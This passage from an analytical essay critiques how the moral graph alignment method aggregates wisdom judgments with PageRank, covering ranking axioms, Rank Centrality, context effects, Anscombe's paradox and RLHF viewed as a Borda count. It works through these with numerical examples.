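With a damping factor of 0.85, the threshold is about 6.67. Six lesser values would bring B to 6.10, and a seventh would take it past the threshold. In the random walk, the walker at B continues to C only 85% of the time. C also receives visits from random jumps, but once B is visited often enough, these no longer make up for the 15% of visits to B that don't continue to C.

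This problem arises only when many lesser values converge on B. A single chain of upgrades never causes it, however long, because the scores along the chain approach 6.67 without reaching it. In a graph without cycles, B needs at least seven values below it, directly or through chains. That is possible in a graph of 85 values, but it can't be common in the 2023 graph, where the average value had just over one upgrade leading to it.

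The failure also depends on missing comparisons. If participants had judged even one of the seven lesser values less wise than both B and C, C would win by 6.97 to 6.53.

The third change is more troubling. Return to three values below B, and suppose participants agree that a new value, H, is also wiser than B. B's score stays at 3.55, but B now divides its support between C and H:

C = H = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 / 2 = 2.51

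B wins. It was in second place when participants knew of one wiser value, and finding another one puts it first.

This can happen in a much smaller graph. If B has m upgrades leaving it, and the values they lead to have no other support, each of those values scores 1 + dB/m. B outranks all of them when

B > 1/(1 − d/m)

With two outgoing upgrades, the threshold is only 1.74, and a value with a single upgrade leading to it scores 1.85. Four values are therefore enough, with one below B and two above it. Moral graphs probably contain many such groups, since people can improve on most values in more than one way.

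| Change to the example | B | C | F | H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 4.02 | 1.85 | – | C |
| Three more values below F | 3.55 | 4.02 | 4.40 | – | F |
| Four more values below B | 6.95 | 6.91 | 1.85 | – | B |
| A second value above B | 3.55 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 2.51 | B |

If participants compared every pair of values in a context, a value that beat all the others would always rank first, for the same reason that weak Pareto holds with full rankings. PageRank therefore works best when the comparisons are complete, but a method that follows chains is then less necessary.

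### What PageRank takes for granted

PageRank's assumptions explain these results. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) proves that PageRank is the only scoring method that satisfies six axioms. The table restates these axioms for values and upgrades.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Node Deletion | Removing a value with no upgrades to or from it changes no other score |
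| Edge Deletion | Removing an upgrade from a value affects only values that can be reached from that value |
| Edge Multiplication | Copying all the upgrades that leave a value, the same number of times each, changes no score |
| Edge Swap | If two values have equal scores and equally many outgoing upgrades, exchanging the ends of one upgrade from each changes no score |
| Node Redirect | Merging two values whose upgrades lead to the same places adds their scores together and changes no others |
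| Baseline | A value with no upgrades to or from it scores its starting weight |

Edge Deletion causes the trouble with H. In a graph without cycles, no path leads from a value back to itself, so the upgrades leaving a value cannot affect its score. This is reasonable for web pages, since a page about gardening is no worse for linking to a better page about roses. But an upgrade from B to C means that people found C wiser than B, which is evidence against choosing B.

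Was and Skibski use tennis to make a similar point about Edge Multiplication. Some researchers have ranked players by drawing a link from the loser of each match to the winner and running PageRank. Multiplying all of the top player's defeats by 1,000 would leave every score unchanged, so that player would still rank first of all time despite having more defeats than anyone else. Suppose the organisers of the moral graph weighted each upgrade by the number of people who agreed with it. If B's only outgoing upgrade was to C, C would receive the same support from B whether eight people had agreed or 800.

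On the web, Edge Multiplication prevents page owners from gaining influence by adding thousands of free links. A participant in MGE judges three stories and can't add more, so the moral graph hardly needs this protection, but it still has the drawbacks of Edge Multiplication.

Node Redirect looks more useful, because MGE constantly merges cards. But the axiom also adds up the starting weights of the merged items, whereas the usual formula gives every value a starting weight of 1. If the software merged A1, A2 and A3 into one card, B's score would fall from 3.55 to 1.85 unless the merged card had a starting weight of 3.

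A value that nobody has compared with anything gets the baseline score of 1, the same as A1, which participants judged less wise than B. PageRank therefore does not distinguish a value with no evidence about it from one with evidence against it.

An earlier set of axioms shows more clearly how web pages differ from values. *Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2005) treats each page as a voter who prefers the pages it links to. The voters are then also the options, and it makes sense for a vote's influence to depend on the voter's rank. If many pages link to a page, its own links may deserve more weight.

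The people who judged the move from B to C may hold neither value, so B's high score does not make their judgment more reliable. Transitivity is a better reason for passing support from B to C, but it does not justify dividing that support between C and other values judged wiser than B. If C and H are both wiser than B, and B is wiser than A1, then both should be wiser than A1, and discovering H does not weaken the case for C.

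Altman and Tennenholtz prove that a version of PageRank without damping is the only ranking rule that satisfies five axioms. The first, isomorphism, requires only that the ranking not depend on the pages' names, which is as reasonable for values as for pages. Another axiom, collapsing, is also fairly easy to accept. Under it, merging two pages that link to the same places does not change the order of the remaining pages, provided that no page links to both and neither links to the other.

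The other three fit values poorly. Under the self edge axiom, a page that gains a link to itself ranks above any page it had tied with, but nobody becomes wiser by moving from a value to itself. Vote by committee lets a page replace its links with links to any number of new pages that pass on its support. For values, this would mean inserting intermediate values that nobody holds.

The proxy axiom applies when a page receives links from several equally ranked pages that link nowhere else, and links to the same number of pages. Removing that page and linking each page that pointed to it directly to a different one of the pages it pointed to must leave the order of the others unchanged. If value B were judged wiser than A1, A2 and A3, and three other values were judged wiser than B, this would replace B with three direct upgrades that nobody had judged. The axiom allows any such pairing because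 it treats support as a quantity and ignores which value improves on which.

The theorem covers only strongly connected graphs, in which every page can be reached from every other by following links. A moral graph with more than one value and no cycles is never strongly connected, so the theorem does not justify using PageRank on it. Was and Skibski add that this axiom system cannot be extended to PageRank with damping.

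### An impossibility theorem for ranking systems

Arrow's theorem has a counterpart in this setting, where the voters are also the options. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) consider two requirements in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*.

The first, which they call transitivity, concerns the quality of a value's support. Suppose each value directly below F can be paired with a different value directly below C that ranks at least as high. Then C must rank at least as high as F, and strictly higher if any value directly below C outranks its partner or has no partner.

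The second is ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives. The order of C and F may depend only on how the values directly below them rank against one another, not on the size of the gaps between those values.

Altman and Tennenholtz prove that no general ranking rule satisfies both transitivity and ranked independence, even under various restrictions on the problem. Weakening transitivity makes a solution possible. Approval voting, which here means ranking items by the number of links to them, satisfies ranked independence but not transitivity, because support from a highly ranked item counts no more than support from any other.

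PageRank satisfies neither transitivity nor ranked independence. If participants found four values wiser than B instead of one, each would score 1.75, below F's 1.85. Transitivity requires the opposite order, because each of the four improves on B, and B ranks far above G, the only value below F. Ranked independence fails when F has four lesser values. F then beats C by 4.40 to 4.02, but adding a fourth value below B raises C to 4.74, and C wins. Ranked independence requires the same result in both cases, because C has one value directly below it that outranks all four of F's.

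However, the theorem is less of an obstacle for moral graphs than for the web, because it depends on cycles, in which an item's rank helps determine the ranks of its own supporters. Without cycles, a simple rule satisfies both requirements. The rule ranks two values by comparing the highest-ranked value directly below each, then the next highest if those tie, and so on. If one value has no more values below it to compare, the other ranks higher. Ranks can then be worked out from the bottom of the graph upwards.

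This rule puts C first in all three altered examples, tied with H in the last. But it favours long chains, which is a different weakness. If F's supporters added a value below G and another below that one, F would overtake C. They would need two extra cards in a chain instead of three side by side.

### Rank Centrality

Other random walks avoid some of PageRank's problems by using the answers themselves and not just the upgrades. *Rank Centrality* (2012) introduced one of these for ranking items from noisy pairwise comparisons. From item i, the walker moves to item j with probability

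P(i, j) = a(i, j) / D

Here a(i, j) is the share of people comparing i and j who preferred j, and D is the largest number of comparisons involving any one item. The walker stays where it is with the remaining probability. An item's score is the proportion of time the walker spends at that item in the long run.

This walk differs from PageRank in two important ways. First, a walker who has moved from B to C can go back if some people preferred B to C, whereas PageRank follows upgrades in one direction only. Second, if people prefer several other values to B, the walker leaves B more often, which lowers B's score. Under PageRank, extra upgrades from B only change where the walker goes next.

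Suppose 15 people judged each pair in the examples, with 12 favouring the upgrade and three favouring the reverse. In the long run, the walker crosses from B to C as often as it crosses back. When it is at B, it is four times as likely to step to C as it is to step back when it is at C, so it spends four times as long at C as at B. Likewise, it spends four times as long at B as at A1. The scores of A1, B and C are therefore in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, whether B has three lesser values or seven. If H is added, it gets the same score as C, and the ratio between B and C doesn't change.

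The statistical case for Rank Centrality assumes that each item has a hidden strength w, and that people prefer j to i with probability w(j)/(w(i) + w(j)). As the number of answers grows, the observed shares approach these probabilities. The walk then spends time at each item in proportion to its strength, because the flow between i and j is equal in both directions:

w(i) × w(j)/(w(i) + w(j)) = w(j) × w(i)/(w(i) + w(j))

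*Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that the result approximates the true strengths when the number of answers is limited. PageRank has no comparable guarantee for wisdom judgments, because nobody has proposed a model of how people answer that would make its scores estimates of how wise a value is.

The assumption is strong, but the organisers could test it. If people favour B over A1 by four to one and C over B by four to one, they should favour C over A1 by 16 to one, meaning about 94% of them choose C. A much lower share would suggest that the values don't lie on a single scale of wisdom.

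Using Rank Centrality would also require changes to MGE. The organisers would have to know how many people thought the reverse move was wiser, and a "no" does not show that someone thought so. Unanimous pairs would need an adjustment too, because without dissent the walker never goes back down and every value below the top scores zero. A common solution is to add an imaginary vote on each side. Small panels would make the scores unstable. If the public favours an upgrade by four to one, a panel of 15 could easily split 10 to five or 14 to one, giving a ratio of 2 or 14 instead of 4.

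Rank Centrality also cannot compare two values unless a chain of comparisons connects them. In the example, C and F belong to separate groups, so Rank Centrality, unlike PageRank, cannot order them.

Researchers are already trying methods of this kind on AI preference data. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) tests Rank Centrality alongside two other classical methods. One finds the scores that make the observed answers most likely, and the other finds the scores that best fit those answers by least squares.

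### The evidence from "Informed Autonomy"

The main empirical argument for PageRank is the rise of "Informed Autonomy" in the abortion scenario, which a ranking by direct votes did not reproduce. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that PageRank brings out expertise, which they define as unique life experience relevant to the question. Here the experts were participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. This definition identifies people with first-hand knowledge, who may not have especially good judgment about the subject. It also misses anyone who had the experience but chose not to mention it to the chatbot.

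The experts disagreed. "Informed Autonomy" came up in only about 13 of their 60 conversations, and the other 47 or so produced 19 different values. One participant, whose interview the paper reproduces, said she would have had an abortion when she once thought she was pregnant. She had since changed her mind as her faith matured, and her card was "Religious Adherence". She may well count as an expert by this definition, but a different value won in the religious branch.

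The paper's abstract reports that expert values "often" rise to the top, but its chart shows only this one. A fairer test would track all 20 expert values and compare them with values that no expert expressed. If the experts' values generally rose and the others did not, that would be good evidence that MGE finds relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance.

Each participant saw six values and voted for those that seemed wise for their scenario. The software chose the six closest to the participant's own value from a pool of the newest values and those with the most votes per viewing. If these are the direct votes used for comparison in the chart, the ranking they produce partly reflects which values the software displayed.

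PageRank's tendency to favour values with many others below them could also explain the rise. As more people took part, they may have submitted more cards about autonomy that others judged less wise than "Informed Autonomy". Those cards could have lifted it in the ranking, just as three extra cards lifted F above C. To test this, researchers could apply Rank Centrality to the study's data, adding participants in the same order, and check whether "Informed Autonomy" still rises.

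### Repairs

In a talk about the work, Klingefjord and colleagues refer to "algorithms like PageRank". Nothing else in MGE depends on PageRank, so the organisers could modify or replace it without changing what they ask participants.

| Method | Three more values below F | Four more values below B | A second value above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, damping 0.85 | F | B | B |
| PageRank, damping 0.99 | F | C | B |
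| PageRank among undominated values only | F | C | C and H tie |
| Katz centrality, factor 0.85 | F | B | C and H tie |
| Number of values below | C and F tie | C | C and H tie |
| Rank Centrality | C, F not comparable | C, F not comparable | C and H tie, F not comparable |

Raising the damping factor to 0.99 moves the threshold for B to outrank C from 6.67 to 100, which should be high enough for any realistic context. This change does not fix the problem of divided support, so B still wins when participants discover H.

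Ranking only the undominated values is the simplest repair. B can no longer win, because participants have found something wiser. But dividing support still distorts the ranking of the remaining values. When B has four wiser values above it, each scores 1.75 and F wins with 1.85, so finding more ways to improve on B helps F, an unrelated value. The filter also lets a single upgrade eliminate any value. Under the majority test, eight of 15 people could remove C by preferring a new card, and a value that nobody had compared with anything would remain.

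Katz centrality, a relative of PageRank, passes a value's full support along every outgoing upgrade. *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (2021) characterises each method by five axioms. The two methods share four, and PageRank's fifth is Edge Multiplication, which causes the tennis paradox. Katz centrality solves the problem with H, but its damping still lets B outrank C when seven values lie below B.

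Ranking each value by the number of values below it, directly or through chains, removes the damping and the division. In a graph without cycles, a wiser value always ranks above the values it improves on, because its count includes those values and everything below them. This seems closer to a transitive vote than PageRank does. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on the judgments being transitive, so one mistaken upgrade near the top of a long chain can move a whole branch.

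None of these changes stops people from gaining by submitting lesser values. In the first altered example, C and F each have four values below them, so one more card below F would put it ahead. Counting people instead of cards would help. Each value's score would be the number of participants whose own value is that one or lies below it, so four people would add the same amount whether they wrote four cards or shared one. This also matches the institute's original argument, in which Alice counts as a supporter of Carla's value. However, popularity would matter again, and a value could win because many people hold inferior versions of it.

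A better solution is to collect the missing comparison. In the original example, C and F are the only undominated values, and a panel of 15 could judge stories about moving between them in both directions. If they found C wiser, C would win under every method in the table, even with three extra values below F. Four undominated values would require judging six pairs, and ten would require 45, so this is practical only when the first round leaves few undominated values.

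The panel might also answer that C and F are parallel concerns and that moving between them is only a shift in focus. In that case, no ranking method should pick a winner, even if the scores are far apart. The developers could keep both values and try to describe more narrowly the situations in which each applies.

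## Dependence on context

A value that wins in one context can lose in another, so the result of a moral graph depends on who defines the contexts and how.

### A separate ranking for each context

Let E(c) be the upgrades tagged with context c. The procedure takes one context at a time, ignores all other upgrades, and ranks the values by PageRank:

R(c) = PageRank(V, E(c))

Aggregation produces a separate ranking for each context and no overall ranking, so the claim that curiosity is wiser than discipline is incomplete without a context.

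Klingefjord and colleagues say they find winning values "for each context", which most naturally means that they run PageRank separately on each context's part of the graph. If they instead ran it once on the whole graph and then picked the best-scoring value in each context, support from one context would count in another. For example, suppose the graph has an upgrade from A to B for when someone is in distress, and an upgrade from B to C for when someone faces a decision. C scores 1.85 if PageRank uses only the decision context, but 2.57 if it uses the whole graph.

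The number of contexts in the 2023 study is also unclear. Klingefjord and colleagues write that in their experiments "the context is simply the prompt". That would mean three contexts, one per scenario, yet the paper shows winning values for two contexts within each scenario. With at least six contexts, and if each upgrade applied to only one, the 100 upgrades would average at most 17 per context. But the Meaning Alignment Institute describes an upgrade as holding within a set of contexts, so some upgrades may count in several rankings.

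### Which disagreements disappear

Klingefjord and colleagues think conflicts between values are often illusory, mainly because people offer slogans instead of values, and partly because they have different contexts in mind.

Suppose 20 people are asked whether discipline or curiosity is wiser for a child who refuses to do homework. Twelve picture a bored child and choose curiosity. Eight picture a child with a test tomorrow and choose discipline. Curiosity wins 12 to 8, and a single vote would apply that result to both children, even though the two groups judged different situations. If the organisers ask about each situation separately, all 20 may agree on curiosity for the bored child and discipline for the child with the test.

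One Christian participant's card, "Religious Adherence", tells ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own, and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". That restriction is a context, but the card does not include it, and the study took its contexts from the scenarios rather than the interviews. The card suits a question from a Christian girl, but it could later apply to users the participant had excluded.

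Contexts do not help when people picture the same situation and still disagree. If the 20 people all imagine the same child with the same test and split 12 to 8, a more detailed description may not change the split. With three values, their rankings can produce Condorcet's paradox within that context. Arrow's theorem also applies to each context separately if everyone can submit a full ranking. A rule that met the theorem's other conditions would need a dictator in every context, though the dictator could differ between contexts.

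Narrowing a context can also hide a disagreement without settling it. Participants who disagree about advice on abortion might all accept a religious value "when the user wants guidance from their faith" and a different one "when the user wants to decide for themselves". But the girl in the scenario says only that she is Christian and considering an abortion. The model has to select one of these contexts, and the participants' original disagreement may have been about which one fits her.

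### Who draws the contexts

A language model writes the contexts, and participants see them when they judge a story. They can reject an upgrade in the context they see, but neither the 2023 report nor the 2024 paper describes a way to propose a different context. A "no" is therefore ambiguous in another way, since it might mean either that the new value is not wiser or that the context covers situations that call for different answers.

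Whoever writes the contexts decides which questions the group will answer, much as a committee chair does by setting an agenda. For example, "When motivation is an issue" and "When a child has broken a promise to study" both accurately describe the same household, but the first draws attention to what curiosity does well, while the second might favour discipline. The organisers could change which value wins by choosing one context over the other.

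Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, studies this kind of power in general, asking when a group's yes-or-no judgments stay the same whatever set of statements it considers. The two central conditions are that the rule decides each statement separately and that it respects every consensus, including one that people's answers only imply. Dietrich proves that for almost all agendas, only a dictatorship satisfies both.

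The upgrade test is applied to each pair of values separately in each context, so adding an unrelated context does not change existing counts. But replacing a broad context with two narrow ones replaces one question with two others, which can change the winners. The organisers could limit the influence of the choice of contexts by having several people or models write them independently and checking whether the winners change. They could also ask participants what about the situation would affect their answer before showing them any context label.

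### How finely to divide

Narrow contexts require more judgments. Comparing ten values thoroughly in one context takes 675 judgments, so the 2023 study could have covered only two contexts. The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to expand from three cases to 100. Even with one context per case, full coverage would take 67,500 judgments, or 22,500 participants judging three stories each.

With a fixed number of judgments, the best way to divide contexts depends on how much the right answer varies between situations. Suppose a broad context includes three situations, and 15 people judge one pair. Each person is right 60% of the time about the situation they have in mind. The organisers can pool all 15 answers, with five people picturing each situation, or treat the situations as separate contexts with five judges each. The table shows how often the majority is right about a situation chosen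 at random from the three.

| | One broad context | Three narrow contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer is right in all three situations | 79% | 68% |
| One situation calls for the opposite answer | 54% | 68% |

Splitting loses about 10 percentage points if the situations are alike and gains about 15 if one differs. If these are the only two possibilities, splitting is worthwhile when the chance that one differs is above about 41%.

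The organisers could start with broad contexts and split only those where answers are divided. If the division came from people picturing different situations, agreement should rise within each new context. If agreement stays the same, people probably disagree about the values themselves. This check needs new participants, because some way of splitting the original answers will almost always appear to raise agreement by chance.

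### Merging contexts

Developers may also want to combine contexts, either because two labels mean nearly the same thing or because a conversation fits both. Combining them can create problems that neither context had alone. Suppose participants accept these upgrades.

| Context | Upgrades | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| When motivation is an issue | A → B, B → C | C |
| When there is a test tomorrow | C → A | A |
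| Both contexts merged | A → B → C → A | Three-way tie |

Neither context has a cycle, and nobody has contradicted themselves, since C can be wiser than A on an ordinary evening and less wise the night before a test. The merged graph has no undominated value, and PageRank scores all three values equally. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of the cycle in their graph, but doing so here would remove every upgrade.

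A stricter rule for merging does not easily prevent cycles. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) studies graphs whose arrows represent attacks between arguments, but its reasoning also applies to upgrades. Suppose each context's graph is one voter, and the rule decides every arrow by the same method, looking only at which graphs contain it. If there are at least as many values as contexts, the rule can guarantee a merged graph without cycles only by giving some context a veto, so that the merged graph never contains an arrow missing from that context's graph.

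Suppose no context has a veto. Then for each context, some group of the other contexts can get an arrow accepted without it. Take a loop with one arrow per context, and let each arrow be supported by a group that leaves out a different context. Each context is missing an arrow of the loop, so no context's own graph has a cycle, but the rule accepts every arrow, so the merged graph has one.

The safest method is what Endriss and Grandi call the intersection rule, which keeps only the arrows that appear in every graph. The result has no cycles if the original graphs had none. But two contexts in a sparse moral graph may share few upgrades, and in the example the two contexts share none.

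Merging can also change the winner without creating a cycle. Suppose B has an upgrade to C in both contexts. In one context, three lesser values have upgrades to B, and in the other, four different values do.

| | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context, three values below B | 3.55 | 4.02 | C |
| Second context, four values below B | 4.40 | 4.74 | C |
| Merged, seven values below B | 6.95 | 6.91 | B |

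C wins in each context but loses when the developers combine the contexts. The majority test for a single upgrade cannot reverse this way, because if more people say yes than no in each context, more say yes than no in total. The reversal comes from PageRank, which ranks B above C once seven lesser values support B.

### Majorities that most people reject

Keeping contexts separate creates another difficulty when one reply involves several of them. A message from the girl in the abortion scenario might call for one value because she is in distress, another because she faces a decision, and a third because she is asking about faith. Suppose that in each of these contexts, five people choose between two values, X and Y, and that each context has its own X and Y.

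| Person | Distress | Decision | Faith | Reply follows this person's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Y | In 1 of 3 contexts |
| Ben | Y | X | Y | In 1 of 3 contexts |
| Cleo | Y | Y | X | In 1 of 3 contexts |
| Dev | X | X | X | In 3 of 3 contexts |
| Ema | X | X | X | In 3 of 3 contexts |
| Majority | X | X | X | |

X wins by three to two in every context, so the reply follows X throughout. But Ana, Ben and Cleo each disagree with it in two of the three contexts. If each person supports a reply that follows their judgment in most contexts, the group rejects this reply by three votes to two. It would accept the opposite reply, which follows the losing value in every context, by the same margin.

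This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines it as more than half the voters disagreeing with the majority on more than half the topics. The votes in the table come from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), which uses them for decisions such as the separate policies in a party's platform.

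The paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters of the people, because disagreements with the majority then make up at most a quarter of all answers. The paradox requires more than half the people to each disagree with the majority in more than half the contexts, which would bring disagreements to more than a quarter of all answers. In the example, the majorities average only 60%.

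Similarity between people can also rule out the paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result by Laffond and Lainé that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41.4% of the issues. With three contexts, no two people may differ in more than one, so the result does not apply to Ana and Ben, who differ in two.

A compromise can sometimes fix the result. If the reply switches to Y in the faith context, it follows the judgments of Ana, Ben, Dev and Ema in two contexts each, so four of the five accept it, though it goes against Cleo's judgment in all three. When people agree on how much weight each context gets, Baharav and colleagues prove that some combination of choices always matches the majority's on more than half the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents. When people weight the contexts differently,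 the nearest combination with that level of support can be arbitrarily far from the majority's choices. The three-quarters rule still works in that case, provided the average takes the different weights into account.

A moral graph may have some protection, because the 2023 test for upgrades blocks an arrow that a substantial minority opposes. But high agreement on each upgrade does not show that three quarters of people would accept the winning value in each context, since PageRank also counts support through chains of upgrades. The organisers could test this by showing participants complete replies. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they collected opinions only about the moral graph, not about how a model trained on it behaves.

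### Weights that depend on context

Contexts can also determine how much each moral view counts. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study a machine that has to combine several ethical theories. Each theory t gives every action x a score, t(x), and has a starting weight, c(t), called its moral credence, which might be the share of the public that endorses the theory. Features of the situation then adjust this weight separately for each action:

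adjusted weight of t for x = α × g(x, t) × c(t)

Here g(x, t) is a number greater than 0 and at most 1 that is lower when the theory is less suited to judging that action. The factor α scales the weights for each action so that they add up to 1. If several features matter, the formula multiplies their numbers together. The machine picks the action with the highest weighted average score.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot can save only one room. It uses two theories. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action, while two-level utilitarianism follows a moral rule if one applies and otherwise calculates consequences. The rule to save lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin.

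The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so the model multiplies the weight of any theory that relies on calculation by 0.1. Both theories rely on calculation for the left room, so their relative weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only act utilitarianism does, and its relative weight falls to about 0.13.

| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
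|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. This violates weak Pareto, the condition that a unanimous preference should prevail. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur for any method with two properties. First, the context can turn the starting weights into any other set of weights. Second, whenever one theory scores an action higher than some theory scores a second action, some set of adjusted weights makes the first action win. The weighted average has the second property. The formula above has the first, as does a more cautious version that uses the lowest of the numbers instead of multiplying them.

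Szabo and Modgil regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university admitted men at a higher rate overall, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the left room's average depends mostly on the theory that gives low scores, while the right room's average depends mostly on the theory that gives high scores. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a defect, and that weak Pareto may be the wrong standard when context matters.

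That conclusion is debatable. The violation requires different weights for the two actions. If the robot used the same weights for both, left would win by 2.2 to 1.2 with the left room's weights and by about 3.61 to 2.61 with the right room's. An unreliable prediction is a reason to doubt a theory's score for the left room, but it is less clear why it should give more influence to another theory whose score for that room is equally unreliable.

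The theorem does not apply directly to moral graphs, because MGE does not give values numerical scores and its contexts sort judgments into separate counts without changing anyone's weight. When participants compare A with B, each answer counts once, so a unanimous judgment produces an upgrade. The theorem would become relevant if the organisers scored each value separately and gave participants more weight for the values they knew most about. A religious participant might then count heavily in the score for a faith value and lightly in the score for an autonomy value, and the final ranking could contradict every participant's own ranking. The organisers could avoid this by giving each participant the same weight for both values in a comparison.

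The closest parallel in this design is the merged graph in which B beats C even though it loses to C in both contexts.

### Matching a conversation to a context

A trained model has to match a new conversation to a stored context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design used a function to select the part of the graph that concerned "morally similar" prompts, and aggregated only that part. The institute suspected that existing models could judge moral similarity well and expected a small amount of human data to confirm this.

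Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrate a version of this with GPT-4 in a conversation about a child who does not want to take his prescribed Ritalin. At each step, the model writes short descriptions of the current context and matches them to the contexts stored with the upgrades. It then retrieves a winning values card, works out which items on the card apply, and writes a reply. The conversation differs from the study's three scenarios, so the demonstration shows that the cards can guide replies to new questions. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often the matching is right, though they say that language models already identify contexts well.

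Even a low error rate would matter in a long conversation. If the model picks the right context 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it picks the right context for ten replies in a row only about 35% of the time. A wrong match can also defeat the purpose of the votes, since the model may follow a value that participants chose for a different situation.

The institute hopes that tying each value to a limited stretch of conversation will stop a model from pushing any one value too far. Klingefjord and colleagues also say that different branches of the graph support one another, because the context changes as a conversation goes on. If a parent asking for advice starts to panic, the model can switch to a value suited to distress. This works when one context follows another. If a single message fits two contexts with different winning values, the model needs a further rule for choosing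 between the values or combining them, which the published method does not include.

### Whether the values depend on context

One result from the 2023 study seems to count against the claim that values are highly contextual. Participants voted on cards from all three scenarios. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times these appeared, and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the times. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations.

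If a card written for a question about the weapons of January 6 works just as well for advice about abortion, the scenario it came from is weak evidence of where it belongs. This result counts against treating each prompt as a context, but contexts can still be useful. A context such as "when advising someone in distress" can apply to several scenarios, so a card could be tied closely to that context and still be popular in all three scenarios.

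Even this conclusion is uncertain because of how the software chose the cards. It displayed those closest to the participant's own value, so a card from another scenario appeared only if it resembled something the participant already cared about. The test shows that participants like such cards equally well whichever scenario they came from, but they might have liked a random card from another scenario much less. The overall percentages could also hide differences between scenarios, for example if participants preferred cards from their own scenario on abortion and cards from elsewhere on weapons.

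A direct test would keep the two values and the story as similar as possible and change only the context. If 80% of people accept the move from discipline to curiosity when a child is bored, but only 60% accept it the night before a test, acceptance depends on the context. Detecting a difference that large four times out of five would require about 80 people per context, far more than the 15 or so judgments per upgrade that the 2023 study could provide.

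## Comparison with voting rules for training on preferences

RLHF, the training method that Klingefjord and colleagues want to improve on, also has to combine the answers of people who disagree. Researchers have worked out which voting rule it resembles and proposed several replacements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and points out that developers who treat disagreement as random error still resolve it in a particular way, whether or not they chose it deliberately.

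### RLHF as a Borda count

In standard RLHF, people see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each reply x a score r(x), by assuming that people pick x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Rank Centrality, with each item's strength equal to e^r. If two replies have equal scores, people split evenly between them, and if one scores 1 higher, 73% pick it. Developers choose the scores that make the observed answers most likely. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

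These scores rank replies exactly as the Borda count does if developers have unlimited comparisons, draw rivals from one fixed pool, and can give each reply any score. At the best fit, the predicted share of comparisons that a reply wins equals the share it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores order replies by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival.

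*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The last column of the table gives the Bradley–Terry scores for these votes, with blue set to zero.

| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
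|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.31 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | −1.24 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score enough to make up for losing to blue.

Without green, blue would win by three votes to two, so RLHF violates independence. Green also comes directly below red on every list, as a slightly worse copy of red would. Copies are a practical problem because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of versions in the data may depend more on how developers sampled replies than on what people want.

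A repair by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues gives a reply less weight when it has many close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that people's preferences change gradually from one reply to a similar one, so people should divide almost evenly between near-copies. If red and green are near-copies but everyone prefers red to green, halving the weight of both still leaves red slightly ahead of blue.

A moral graph built from these five full rankings with the majority test would select blue. Red and green would both have upgrades to blue, and PageRank would give blue a score of 2.64 and red 1.43. RLHF also selects blue if developers record only the majority's answer for each pair before fitting the scores, which Halpern and colleagues say is common practice. RLHF then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. The majority test for upgrades also discards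 the size of each majority, treating 51% the same as 99%.

Defenders of the Borda count argue that it favours replies acceptable to many kinds of people over replies that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics answer that this rewards blandness.

### Reward models that cannot fit every ranking

A working reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from features of the reply instead of storing a separate score for each one. It uses the same parameters for every reply. In the simplest case, each reply is represented by a list of numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of them.

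This limits the rankings the model can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three replies whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest and a negative weight does the reverse, so the middle reply can never come first, even if everyone likes it best.

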